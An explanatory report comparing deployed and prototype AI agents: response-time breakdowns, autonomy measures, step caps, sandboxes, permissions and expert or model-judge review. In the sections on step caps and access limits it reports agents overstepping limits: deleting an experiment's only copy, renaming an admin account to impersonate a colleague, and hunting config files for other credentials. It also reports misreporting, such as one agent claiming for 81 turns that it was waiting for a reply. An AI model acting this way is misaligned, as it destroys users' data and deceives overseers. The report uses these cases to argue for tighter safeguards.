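# Deployed and prototype AI agents: differences in autonomy, response time and number of models

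## What counts as an agent, a prototype and a deployment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools over several steps to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search, a command line or a program that sends email. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Developers and researchers also build many agents that nobody depends on, to test an idea or show that it can work. Three measures help compare the two groups: how long an agent may take, how far it runs before a person steps in, and how many distinct models it combines.

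The main direct comparison is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and used interviews to examine 20 systems that had real users. It defines agents as systems that combine foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude) with optional tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. However, survey respondents could describe any system they themselves called an agent, even if it didn't meet this definition.

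There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. A chain of model calls without tools could count as an agent under Pan and colleagues' definition but would not under Anthropic's.

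### The agent loop

An agent is built around a short loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model only produces text. If that text is an answer for the user, the loop ends. Otherwise it contains a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again.

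Anthropic's developer documentation walks through an example task, fixing the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests to read two files, the code and its tests. On the next pass it requests an edit to the code and another test run, and all three tests pass. Finally it reports the fix without requesting a tool, which ends the loop. Each pass makes one model call, as GitHub's *The agent loop* specifies for the Copilot command-line agent, but one call can request several tools. The repair therefore took four model calls and five tool uses.

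The prompt grows with every pass because the harness keeps adding to it. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers and use up the window. Once the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that stands in for it. Developers can also end the loop by capping the number of passes or the amount spent. A cap of two passes would have stopped the test repair before the edit.

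Published sources define "turn" differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Bolin defines a turn as everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, however many tool calls that takes. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a turn is a single pass through the agent's loop, but Anthropic's usage study times a turn from when the agent starts working until it stops. A hundred turns could therefore mean a hundred exchanges with a person or one unattended run with a hundred model calls.

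### Tasks, subtasks and steps

Pan and colleagues divide an agent's work into three levels. The task is the user's goal. It breaks down into logical parts called subtasks, and each subtask consists of steps, which are single actions such as a model call or a tool use.

One of their interview cases is an insurance-approval agent that supports nurses. It always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The researchers published only this simplified outline to protect the interviewee's anonymity. To illustrate, suppose a nurse asks whether a patient's plan will pay for a knee scan.

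1. Coverage lookup: the model requests a search of the plan, the harness runs the search, and the model concludes from the result that the plan pays for scans after six weeks of physiotherapy. This takes three steps, two model calls and one tool use.
2. Medical necessity review: in one call the model requests both the doctor's notes and the clinical guideline. The harness fetches the two documents, and a second model call produces the finding that the patient has had only four weeks of physiotherapy. This takes four steps.
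3. Risk identification: a single model call compares the two findings and marks the case for a person to decide. This is one step.

The task has three subtasks and eight steps, of which five are model calls and three are tool uses.

The developers fixed the order of the subtasks and the output that each must produce. The agent makes only local decisions, such as whether to escalate a case, meaning hand it over to a person. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering post from December 2024, reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Under this stricter definition, a system like this is largely a workflow, because predefined code sets the path through the model calls and tools. The post calls both kinds "agentic systems".

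Pan and colleagues use the term "agent" more broadly and count the insurance system as one. Their usage is better for comparing autonomy, because excluding fixed workflows would remove the most tightly controlled systems from the sample before anyone had measured their autonomy.

### From prototype to production

An agent can pass through several stages between a first demonstration and daily use. The survey asked respondents to pick the stage that best described their system.

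| Stage in the survey | Meaning | Counts as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Active production | The target users work with the complete system in live operation | Yes |
| Pilot or limited deployment | A controlled group of users has the system, for evaluation, a phased rollout or safety testing | Yes |
| Enterprise-grade development | Engineers are building, testing or integrating the system, with no pilot so far | No |
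| Prototype for potential development | An early version works, and its builders hope to turn it into a production system | No |
| Retired or sunset | The organization has shut down, cancelled or replaced the system | No |
| Research or education artifact | An experiment or demonstration that nobody ever intended for production | No |

Respondents who did not know the stage could answer "unknown".

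Pan and colleagues use "deployed agents" for both production and pilot systems. Grouping them is reasonable for the three measures, because a pilot already has real users. In a hospital pilot, for example, nurses have to wait for the agent's results just as they would after the full launch, and a wrong recommendation can affect a real patient. The builders therefore have to decide how long the agent may take and when it must stop and ask, while in a prototype they can leave both undecided.

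A drawback of counting pilots as deployed is that the term then covers everything from a trial with a few colleagues to a service with a million daily users. A small pilot group may be more forgiving than the general public, and its members may know that they are testing something. Among the 20 interview cases, 14 were in full production and six were in the final phase of a pilot.

The systems that don't count as deployed vary just as much. They include agents in enterprise-grade development, which may be weeks from launch with all their limits in place, and research artifacts, which may never need limits. They also include retired agents, even those that once served customers.

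### The three measures and what they miss

Latency tolerance is the longest time from request to result that a system's users accept. The survey asked builders for the maximum allowable end-to-end latency, with answers from microseconds to months. One further answer covered systems with no limit yet, systems still in an exploratory phase and systems for which latency is not critical, so a finished overnight service and a week-old experiment could both fall under it. Because latency tolerance is a maximum, an agent allowed to take minutes may well answer in ten seconds. A separate question asked how problematic the actual latency was compared with the target. A team that commits to a latency target sets a service-level objective, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value or range for a measured service level. An example would be that 95% of insurance reviews in a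 given month finish within two minutes.

Autonomy here means how many steps, or how long, an agent runs before it needs human input. Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" can execute before the user has to provide input, with options ranging from "four or fewer" and "ten or fewer" through tens, hundreds and thousands to no limit. The test repair in Anthropic's example took four cycles of the loop but nine steps, so two careful respondents could have chosen different options for it. Pan and colleagues also interpreted the answers as steps within one subtask, which the question does not specify. The knee scan needs at most four steps in any subtask and eight in total. These ambiguities affect the lowest two options more than the rest, since most of the higher options differ by a factor of ten.

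The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how long it runs. Ten one-second database lookups take ten seconds, while ten runs of a twelve-minute test suite take two hours. The number is even less informative when steps run in parallel. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps on a task, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). If 100 sub-agents split 1,500 steps equally and all worked at the same time, each would perform only 15.

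Running time is also a flawed measure of autonomy. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user, and called the result an imperfect proxy. A faster model, or several sub-agents working in parallel, will finish the same work sooner without being supervised more closely. A run can also be short because the task was small.

The number of steps an agent takes and the time it runs do not measure how dangerous it is. An agent that spends all night reading server logs and cannot change anything may do less harm than one that deletes a single file. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automated checks of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other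 reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are rough and describe single tool calls instead of whole runs, but they are enough to show that more autonomy does not always mean more potential harm. Read-only actions can be risky too. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, more than most of the other examples Anthropic lists.

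Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment rather than a model. Anthropic describes it as the combined result of how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. The same model can wait for approval before every command at one company and work unattended at another.

Model count is the number of distinct models that a system combines on one task. The survey asked for the maximum number "used together to solve a single logical task". A model counts once, no matter how many times the harness calls it or how many agents it runs as. Anthropic's engineers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reported that early versions of their research system made errors such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries". Fifty sub-agents count as one model if they are all copies of it, even though each has its own instructions and context window.

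*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models coordinate such groups, explicitly separates agents from the models they run on. A lead agent, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents during the task and gives each one a configuration of four parts: a role $r_i$, a model $m_i$, a set of tools $\tau_i$ and a local context $c_i$. The number of agents is the number of configurations, plus one for the orchestrator. The model count is the number of different models that the orchestrator and sub-agents use. With fifty sub-agents, it can be anything from 1 to 51, and changing a sub-agent's role, tools or context doesn't affect it.

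## Response time: where the minutes go and who can wait

An agent's response time is the sum of many separate waits. On each pass through the loop, the request may first queue until the provider's hardware is free. The model then reads the prompt, produces its first token and generates the rest of its output one token at a time. Any tool it requests must finish before the next pass can begin. For a task with $n$ passes, the total is

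$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i + f_i + \frac{o_i}{\rho} + t_i\right) + h$$

Here $q_i$ is the queueing time on pass $i$, $f_i$ the time the model needs to read the prompt and produce its first token, $o_i$ the number of output tokens, $\rho$ the model's speed in tokens per second and $t_i$ the tool time. The last term, $h$, is any time the agent spends waiting for a person. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) adds up an agent's model and tool time in the same way. The formula leaves out the harness's work, which *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) measured at up to 9% of the total.

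### A worked example

The repair of auth.ts took four model calls and five tool uses. Suppose an agent performs it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-6 Astra takes about $1.48 + 20.48x + 11.63x^2$ seconds to return its first token, where $x$ is the prompt length in millions of tokens. For a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the wait is about 2.5 seconds. This includes network delay and queueing, so it covers both $q_i$ and $f_i$. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports an output speed of 45 to 49 tokens per second on its page *GPT-6 Astra*.

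The other quantities in the table are assumptions.

| Part of the repair | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for first tokens | 4 calls × 2.5 s | 10 s |
| Generating output | 2,400 tokens ÷ 48 tokens/s | 50 s |
| Running the tests | 2 runs × 30 s | 60 s |
| Reading and editing files | 3 tool uses | under 1 s |
| Total | | about 2 min |

Running tests takes up half of the two-minute repair. If each run of the test suite took twelve minutes, the repair would take 25 minutes, and a model twice as fast would save 30 seconds. If the agent asked permission for the edit and the developer noticed the request ten minutes later, the repair would take twelve minutes instead of two.

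Longer prompts add little time to this repair but a lot to long runs. With a 500,000-token prompt, the first token of each call takes 14.6 seconds to arrive, which adds 48 seconds to the repair. An agent that made 200 such calls would spend 49 minutes waiting for first tokens. The wait for OpenAI's models grows faster than the prompt, probably because their design compares each token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI found that the wait for Claude Sonnet 5 grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

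The number of output tokens is harder to guess. Current models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose how much effort they put into it. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at five settings on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of knowledge, reasoning and agent work:

| Effort | Wait for first token of the answer | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 3.1 min | 43 |
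| Medium | 5.9 s | 6.6 min | 52 |
| High | 36.7 s | 8.0 min | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.5 s | 9.4 min | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.4 s | 19.2 min | 57 |

The model generated tokens at nearly the same speed throughout, but it generated five times as many at maximum effort as at low effort. Five times the tokens would raise the repair's generation time from 50 seconds to more than four minutes.

### Model time and tool time

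In most measurements, the model takes longer than the tools. Model time was 71 to 98% of the total across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar split on AA-Briefcase, a test in which agents build financial models, board presentations and other office documents. Claude Fable 5 generated about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which takes 25.5 minutes, and its tools added 3.1 minutes. Across the models tested, tools took about 12% of the time.

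Other studies have found much larger shares for tools and the environments they run in, mainly because they tested different tasks. Even among coding tasks, the model's share varies widely. *JS²* (2026) attributes 99.87% of the time to the model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose solutions run almost instantly. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which ran coding agents inside containers (isolated software environments), the model took 40 to 45% of the time. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48%, and tools, mostly shell commands that ran tests, took the rest. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), one agent spent over 70% of its time operating a virtual desktop, and another spent 90% running experiments.

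Some published shares of response time depend on delays that the researchers chose. The first measurements in *DynAMO* (2026), a system that runs agents in parallel, showed no tool time because nobody had timed the tools. When the researchers timed them, with delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, tools took 9% of the time. Slower tools would have taken a larger share.

Averages also hide the slowest calls. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the median tool call in *SPORK* (2026) took 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. One such call takes longer than all the model work in the test repair. Heavy load also slows responses. *JS²* shows that when many requests run at once, queueing overtakes token generation as the largest part of model time. A developer who tests a prototype alone on a private server won't see this queueing delay and may discover it only at launch.

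### Who can wait

Whether two minutes is too long depends on what the user would otherwise do. Pan and colleagues' interviewees compared their agents with the person who would do the job instead. They said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to someone on the team. This matters most when the team is short-staffed and the task isn't the user's main job, such as when a nurse has to check insurance details.

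The estimate implies that a colleague would need at least 50 minutes, which is plausible for work that has to wait in a queue. But the estimate comes from people who built the agents and may leave out the time spent checking the result. Only 39% of survey respondents with deployed agents had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative.

Use is synchronous when the user waits for the result and asynchronous when the user can do something else in the meantime. Fifteen of the 20 interview cases can run asynchronously. In seven of them a person reviews the output with relaxed timing, five run as background processes, and three mix patterns. Some systems collect requests and process them hourly or overnight. A faster model helps these systems very little, since a request may wait hours before the agent starts on it. Batch processing can also cut the price, which for Claude Mythos 5.1 drops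 from $50 to $25 per million output tokens on Anthropic's rate card.

The other five cases need real-time responses. Pan and colleagues also count four cases with an explicit latency limit, but the two groups differ. One of the four is a customer-care assistant for sales staff, which they also cite as an example of background work that can take minutes, so an explicit limit can still allow a slow response.

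Similarly, two thirds of the deployed agents in the survey are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Only 14.8% of respondents called latency a critical blocker that they had to resolve immediately. Another 59.3% called it a marginal issue, meaning the agent was slower than they wanted but fast enough to deploy. About 27 people answered, so 14.8% is four systems. The figure probably understates how often slowness stops a project, because a team whose agent was too slow to launch would have no deployed agent to describe. However, the answers barely changed when Pan and colleagues included systems that were not deployed.

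### Voice agents

Two of the five real-time cases are voice agents, and their builders called latency their main challenge. Callers compare these agents with ordinary conversation, where people reply almost at once. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the most common gap between speakers' turns is between 0 and 200 milliseconds across ten languages. People can reply this quickly because they plan what to say while the other person is still talking.

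Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three voice agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played the same recorded lines to each agent over 77 calls and timed the silence from the end of a line to the start of a substantive reply. Two of the agents chain a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer, using the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third uses GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces audio directly. The median waits were 2.6 seconds for Pipecat, 3.1 for LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live, at least twelve times the upper end of the usual gap between human speakers. One reply in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds. The audio did not pass through a telephone network, which would add delay.

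The language model accounts for only part of this time. In Pipecat and LiveKit it produced its first words in about 0.7 seconds. Even with an instant model, a Pipecat reply that needs no tool would still take roughly 1.1 seconds. The agents spend much of the remaining time deciding whether the caller has finished speaking. LiveKit's detector usually did this within 0.6 seconds, but in 31% of replies it waited for its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Developers can shorten the silence it requires, but the agent may then interrupt a caller who pauses mid-sentence. Tool calls added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in all three agents.

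Published latencies for voice agents can be much shorter than the wait a caller experiences. OpenAI gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and the model's own timestamps in the freight test match that figure. The listener waited three times as long, mostly because the audio had to travel to OpenAI's service and back. The waits reported by Pipecat and LiveKit were also too short, by 9% and 22% respectively. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), about voice agents in healthcare, recommends budgeting for the time until the agent starts speaking, which includes speech detection, transcription, synthesis and playback as well as the model's processing time.

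*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, allows much longer delays than human conversation does. It counts a reply as late only if it takes at least 2.75 seconds, or at least 4 seconds if the agent used a tool. A reply within 200 milliseconds, which is normal between people, counts as early. By this standard, the median replies of all three freight agents would be on time, both with and without tools.

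### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of steps or model calls. Interviewed teams commonly do this, usually choosing the cap by rule of thumb, but some tasks then end unfinished. A cap doesn't limit how long each step takes, so a team with a deadline also needs a time limit on each tool.

Lowering the reasoning effort shortens each pass instead. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra took about a third as long as at maximum and scored five points lower on the Intelligence Index. That trade is easier to justify for an agent that looks up delivery dates than for one that reviews medical necessity.

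One interviewed team bypasses most of the reasoning with a database of request types, each stored with the tool calls that handle it. When a request comes in, a similarity search finds the closest type and the system uses its prebuilt tool calls. The team reports that this cuts response times by orders of magnitude. However, someone has to keep the database up to date, and the search can confuse requests that have similar wording but need different actions, such as "cancel my order" and "cancel the gift wrapping on my order".

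Caching can reduce the wait for the first token. Since each prompt in the loop contains the previous one, a provider can store its processing of that part and read only what is new. By Epoch AI's formula, this would save at most four seconds in the test repair, but up to 44 of the 49 minutes in the run with 200 long prompts. Caching also saves money when the agent reuses a prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, against $8 for ordinary input. But caching a prompt that the agent uses only once wastes money. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens for input stored for five minutes, against $10 for input that isn't stored.

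Four interview cases have explicit latency limits. One, a voice agent for cars, combines a proprietary model with techniques such as caching. The other three tune model weights by training a model further on examples from their own field. Tuning can make an agent faster because a small model trained for a narrow job may replace a larger, slower one. Four cases are too few to show that speed was the reason for tuning, and one of the three teams tunes models only for enterprise clients that have suitable data. Tuning takes considerable work, and teams may have to repeat it when the underlying model changes.

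When an agent makes calls in parallel, it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. If the insurance agent needs three seconds to fetch the doctor's notes and two to fetch the guideline, fetching both at once takes three seconds instead of five. *DynAMO* saved time in the same way by overlapping the work of several agents, while each agent still did as much reasoning as before. This only works for subtasks that don't depend on each other's results, and on a busy server the extra simultaneous calls can lengthen the queue.

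In speculative execution, a predictor guesses the next tool call while the model is still generating, and the harness runs it before the model requests it. The result is ready early if the guess is right; otherwise the harness discards it and runs the correct tool. Earlier predictors used a separate model, records of past runs or rules for particular actions, whereas *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains the agent itself to predict its next call. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a client-side version that hides tool time and one inside the model server that also reduces model time.

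The gain from hiding tool time is limited. Tools took 16 to 37% of the time in the three workloads that *SPORK* measured, so hiding all of it would make those agents at most 1.6 times as fast. If a web page takes 70 seconds to load, ten seconds of token generation can hide only ten of them. Wrong guesses also waste computing power, and they are acceptable only for actions that do no harm when unwanted, such as searches but not payments.

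### Time limits in experiments and benchmarks

Respondents accept similar delays from deployed and experimental systems. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the sample, most respondents still accepted response times of minutes. They report that systems without a defined limit were slightly more common in the full sample than among deployed agents, where they made up 17%. Deployed agents account for 53 of the full sample's 84 answers, so the gap between deployed agents and the rest must be about 2.7 times the reported one, though it rests on only 31 answers from outside the deployed group.

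By 2026, several agent benchmarks measured time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added time per task to its Intelligence Index, counting only token generation, and leading models took from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes. AA-Briefcase also includes tool time, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports the average clock time of the whole run, so these times are not comparable. OpenAI used simulated latencies for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

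Most of these benchmarks report time alongside the score but don't count it in the score, so a correct result after 40 minutes scores as much as one after four unless the test has a cut-off. *EVA-Bench*, however, lowers an agent's score for late replies. A team that wants only the highest score on the Intelligence Index would run GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which scores two points more than high effort but takes more than twice as long.

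## How developers limit autonomy, and why

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
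| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that the longest run that still succeeds at a chosen rate $s$ is $\ln s / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of 50%, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore allow much longer runs. A developer who can't make the steps more accurate has to shorten the runs or have something check the work along the way.

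### How well the formula fits real agents

Agents are more likely to get a step wrong when the previous step was wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which annotators had marked the first mistake. On software tasks, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. On tasks in a computer terminal, the rates were 5% and 58%.

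Because errors cluster this way, $p^n$ underestimates the share of flawless runs. With the software rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 14% of 40-step runs would contain none, but with clustering the share is about 30%. The other runs tend to contain several errors each, which makes them harder to rescue.

Some of the clustering probably comes from hard tasks, on which an agent does badly throughout. But errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total, so the models had nothing to plan. The more of the models' earlier answers the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the lower the accuracy at the 100th turn. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

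Agents also repair some of their errors, which $p^n$ does not account for. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 30.5% of runs with at least one mistake still solved the task. The software agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Feedback may not explain the whole gap, since the terminal tasks may have been harder. However, *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, also found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when no error signal prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

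Without such a signal, an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In computer workflows of more than 60 steps, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that high-level mistakes spread undetected for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. The information needed to catch an error is often available much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude did the annotation, so the shares are approximate. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence.

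The formula also treats every error as equally bad. In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in total. None were required by the task, and 75% were irreversible. Developers therefore have to limit what an agent can damage as well as how often it fails.

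### Does an agent have a half-life?

Researchers have also measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, usually defining a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work. This is $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

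Under this model, the task length for 80% success is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% success about one seventieth. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, but only nine-minute tasks with 99% reliability. METR measured a steeper drop in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

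Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, $k$, which describes how the risk changes during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With $k = 0.6$, the agent with a ten-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 31 seconds. METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain", which is a problem for developers because many deployments need 99%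 reliability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of steps in half of its tasks and 90% of steps in the other half. About 63% of all runs get through the first ten steps, and 75% of those get through the next ten. The risk seems to fall only because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

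Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains of arithmetic, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These models used no tools, so the effect may be a different size in agents.

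When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to that of a short task. Developers can therefore make a long task more reliable by splitting it, as long as something checks the result passed from one part to the next.

### Fixed workflows

In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the developers had set the sequence of subtasks in advance, as with the insurance agent. Some of these workflows have more than 20 subtasks. The workflows are especially narrow for agents that serve outside customers. For example, a team may have the agent retrieve from a particular document store at a set point instead of letting it decide whether and where to search.

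A fixed workflow mainly prevents bad plans. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the first mistake was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that 56 of their 95 failed runs were caused by a faulty plan or policy, which the agent would have repeated if restored to an earlier state. When developers choose the plan themselves, they can test it once and reuse it for every case. They also know what each subtask should produce, which makes intermediate results easier to check.

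A fixed workflow keeps the agent from adapting to cases the developers didn't foresee. If a patient qualifies for a scan under a rarely used exception and no subtask looks for exceptions, the insurance agent will either miss the exception or escalate the case. A mistake in the workflow also affects every request. Dividing work into the tasks people use may not suit agents either. Pan and colleagues note that coding assistants now write and test code in a single run, although people often treat these as separate tasks.

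### Step caps

About two thirds of the deployed agents in the survey run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Interviewees set these limits because of complex problems, unpredictable plans and latency. A cap keeps errors from accumulating and stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it also interrupts runs that are going well.

How much a pause for review improves reliability depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. With 99% accuracy per step, a 40-step task succeeds 67% of the time without review. Suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps and has the agent redo any block where they find an error. If the reviewer catches every error, the task always succeeds, after about 44 steps on average. If the reviewer catches half of the faulty blocks, it succeeds 81% of the time.

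A cap on steps also doesn't prevent harmful actions that the agent takes before reaching it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A cap of 30 steps would have prevented most of the waiting, but the agent renamed the account within its first 17 actions. Narrower permissions would have stopped it from doing so.

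### Limits on what an agent can reach

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems and sends engineers a report with a proposed repair. A wrong diagnosis doesn't change the system unless an engineer acts on it. But the agent saves the team only the time needed for diagnosis, since people still make every change. Read-only access also doesn't protect confidential data, which 69% of deployed agents in the survey retrieve.

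Three teams used sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can make changes without affecting live systems. One team's code migration agent edits and tests code in a copy of the real environment, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass automatic checks. A sandboxed agent can do more than a read-only one, but the team has to build the copy and keep it realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

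One team built a wrapper interface, a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the production tools. The layer hides the details of the underlying system from the agent. Such a layer could let an agent restart one service without giving it a command line on which it could also delete files. However, developers have to write and maintain every function, and the agent can't do anything that the layer leaves out.

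Another team tried to give its agent the same permissions as the person using it, so that an employee could not use the agent to read a colleague's salary. This proved difficult because the agent could get around the restrictions when the tools and documents it used had conflicting permissions. Even if the restrictions worked perfectly, a user's permissions may be far broader than the task requires. For example, an administrator may want an agent only to tidy up a mailing list, but the agent would also have permission to rename accounts.

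Agents also look for ways around obstacles. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model tries to help but goes beyond what the user intended. Withholding a permission is more reliable than a written instruction to stay within bounds, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

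### Approval by an expert

In many of the interview cases, a human expert makes the final decision. Expert approval can catch errors that no simple rule covers, such as a misreading of a patient's history. It is often the only quick check available. An insurance recommendation, for example, is ultimately judged by whether it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment, which may take months to emerge. However, the agent can handle only as many cases as the experts have time to review.

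Seven of the 20 teams reduce this work by using a language model as a judge, which rates its confidence in each response. Responses rated above a set threshold go out automatically. An expert checks the rest, along with a random sample (for example, 5%) of those the judge accepted. This makes good use of the expert's time if the judge's confidence ratings are accurate.

A model acting as judge may not always be reliable. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agent runs, and the best succeeded in fewer than a third. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed, but each one either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. Checking a small random sample of the responses a judge accepts is also a slow way to find a problem. If the judge accepts 1,000 responses a week and 2% of them are wrong, a 5% sample will contain about one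 of the 20 errors.

### When an agent can explore freely

Only one of the 20 cases, an agent for infrastructure maintenance, explores without a set path. It works exclusively in sandboxes, and its changes must pass a strict series of automatic builds and tests before they reach the live system. The agent can break something in the sandbox and start again without doing harm, and the tests reject most bad results, so a person doesn't have to check its work every few steps.

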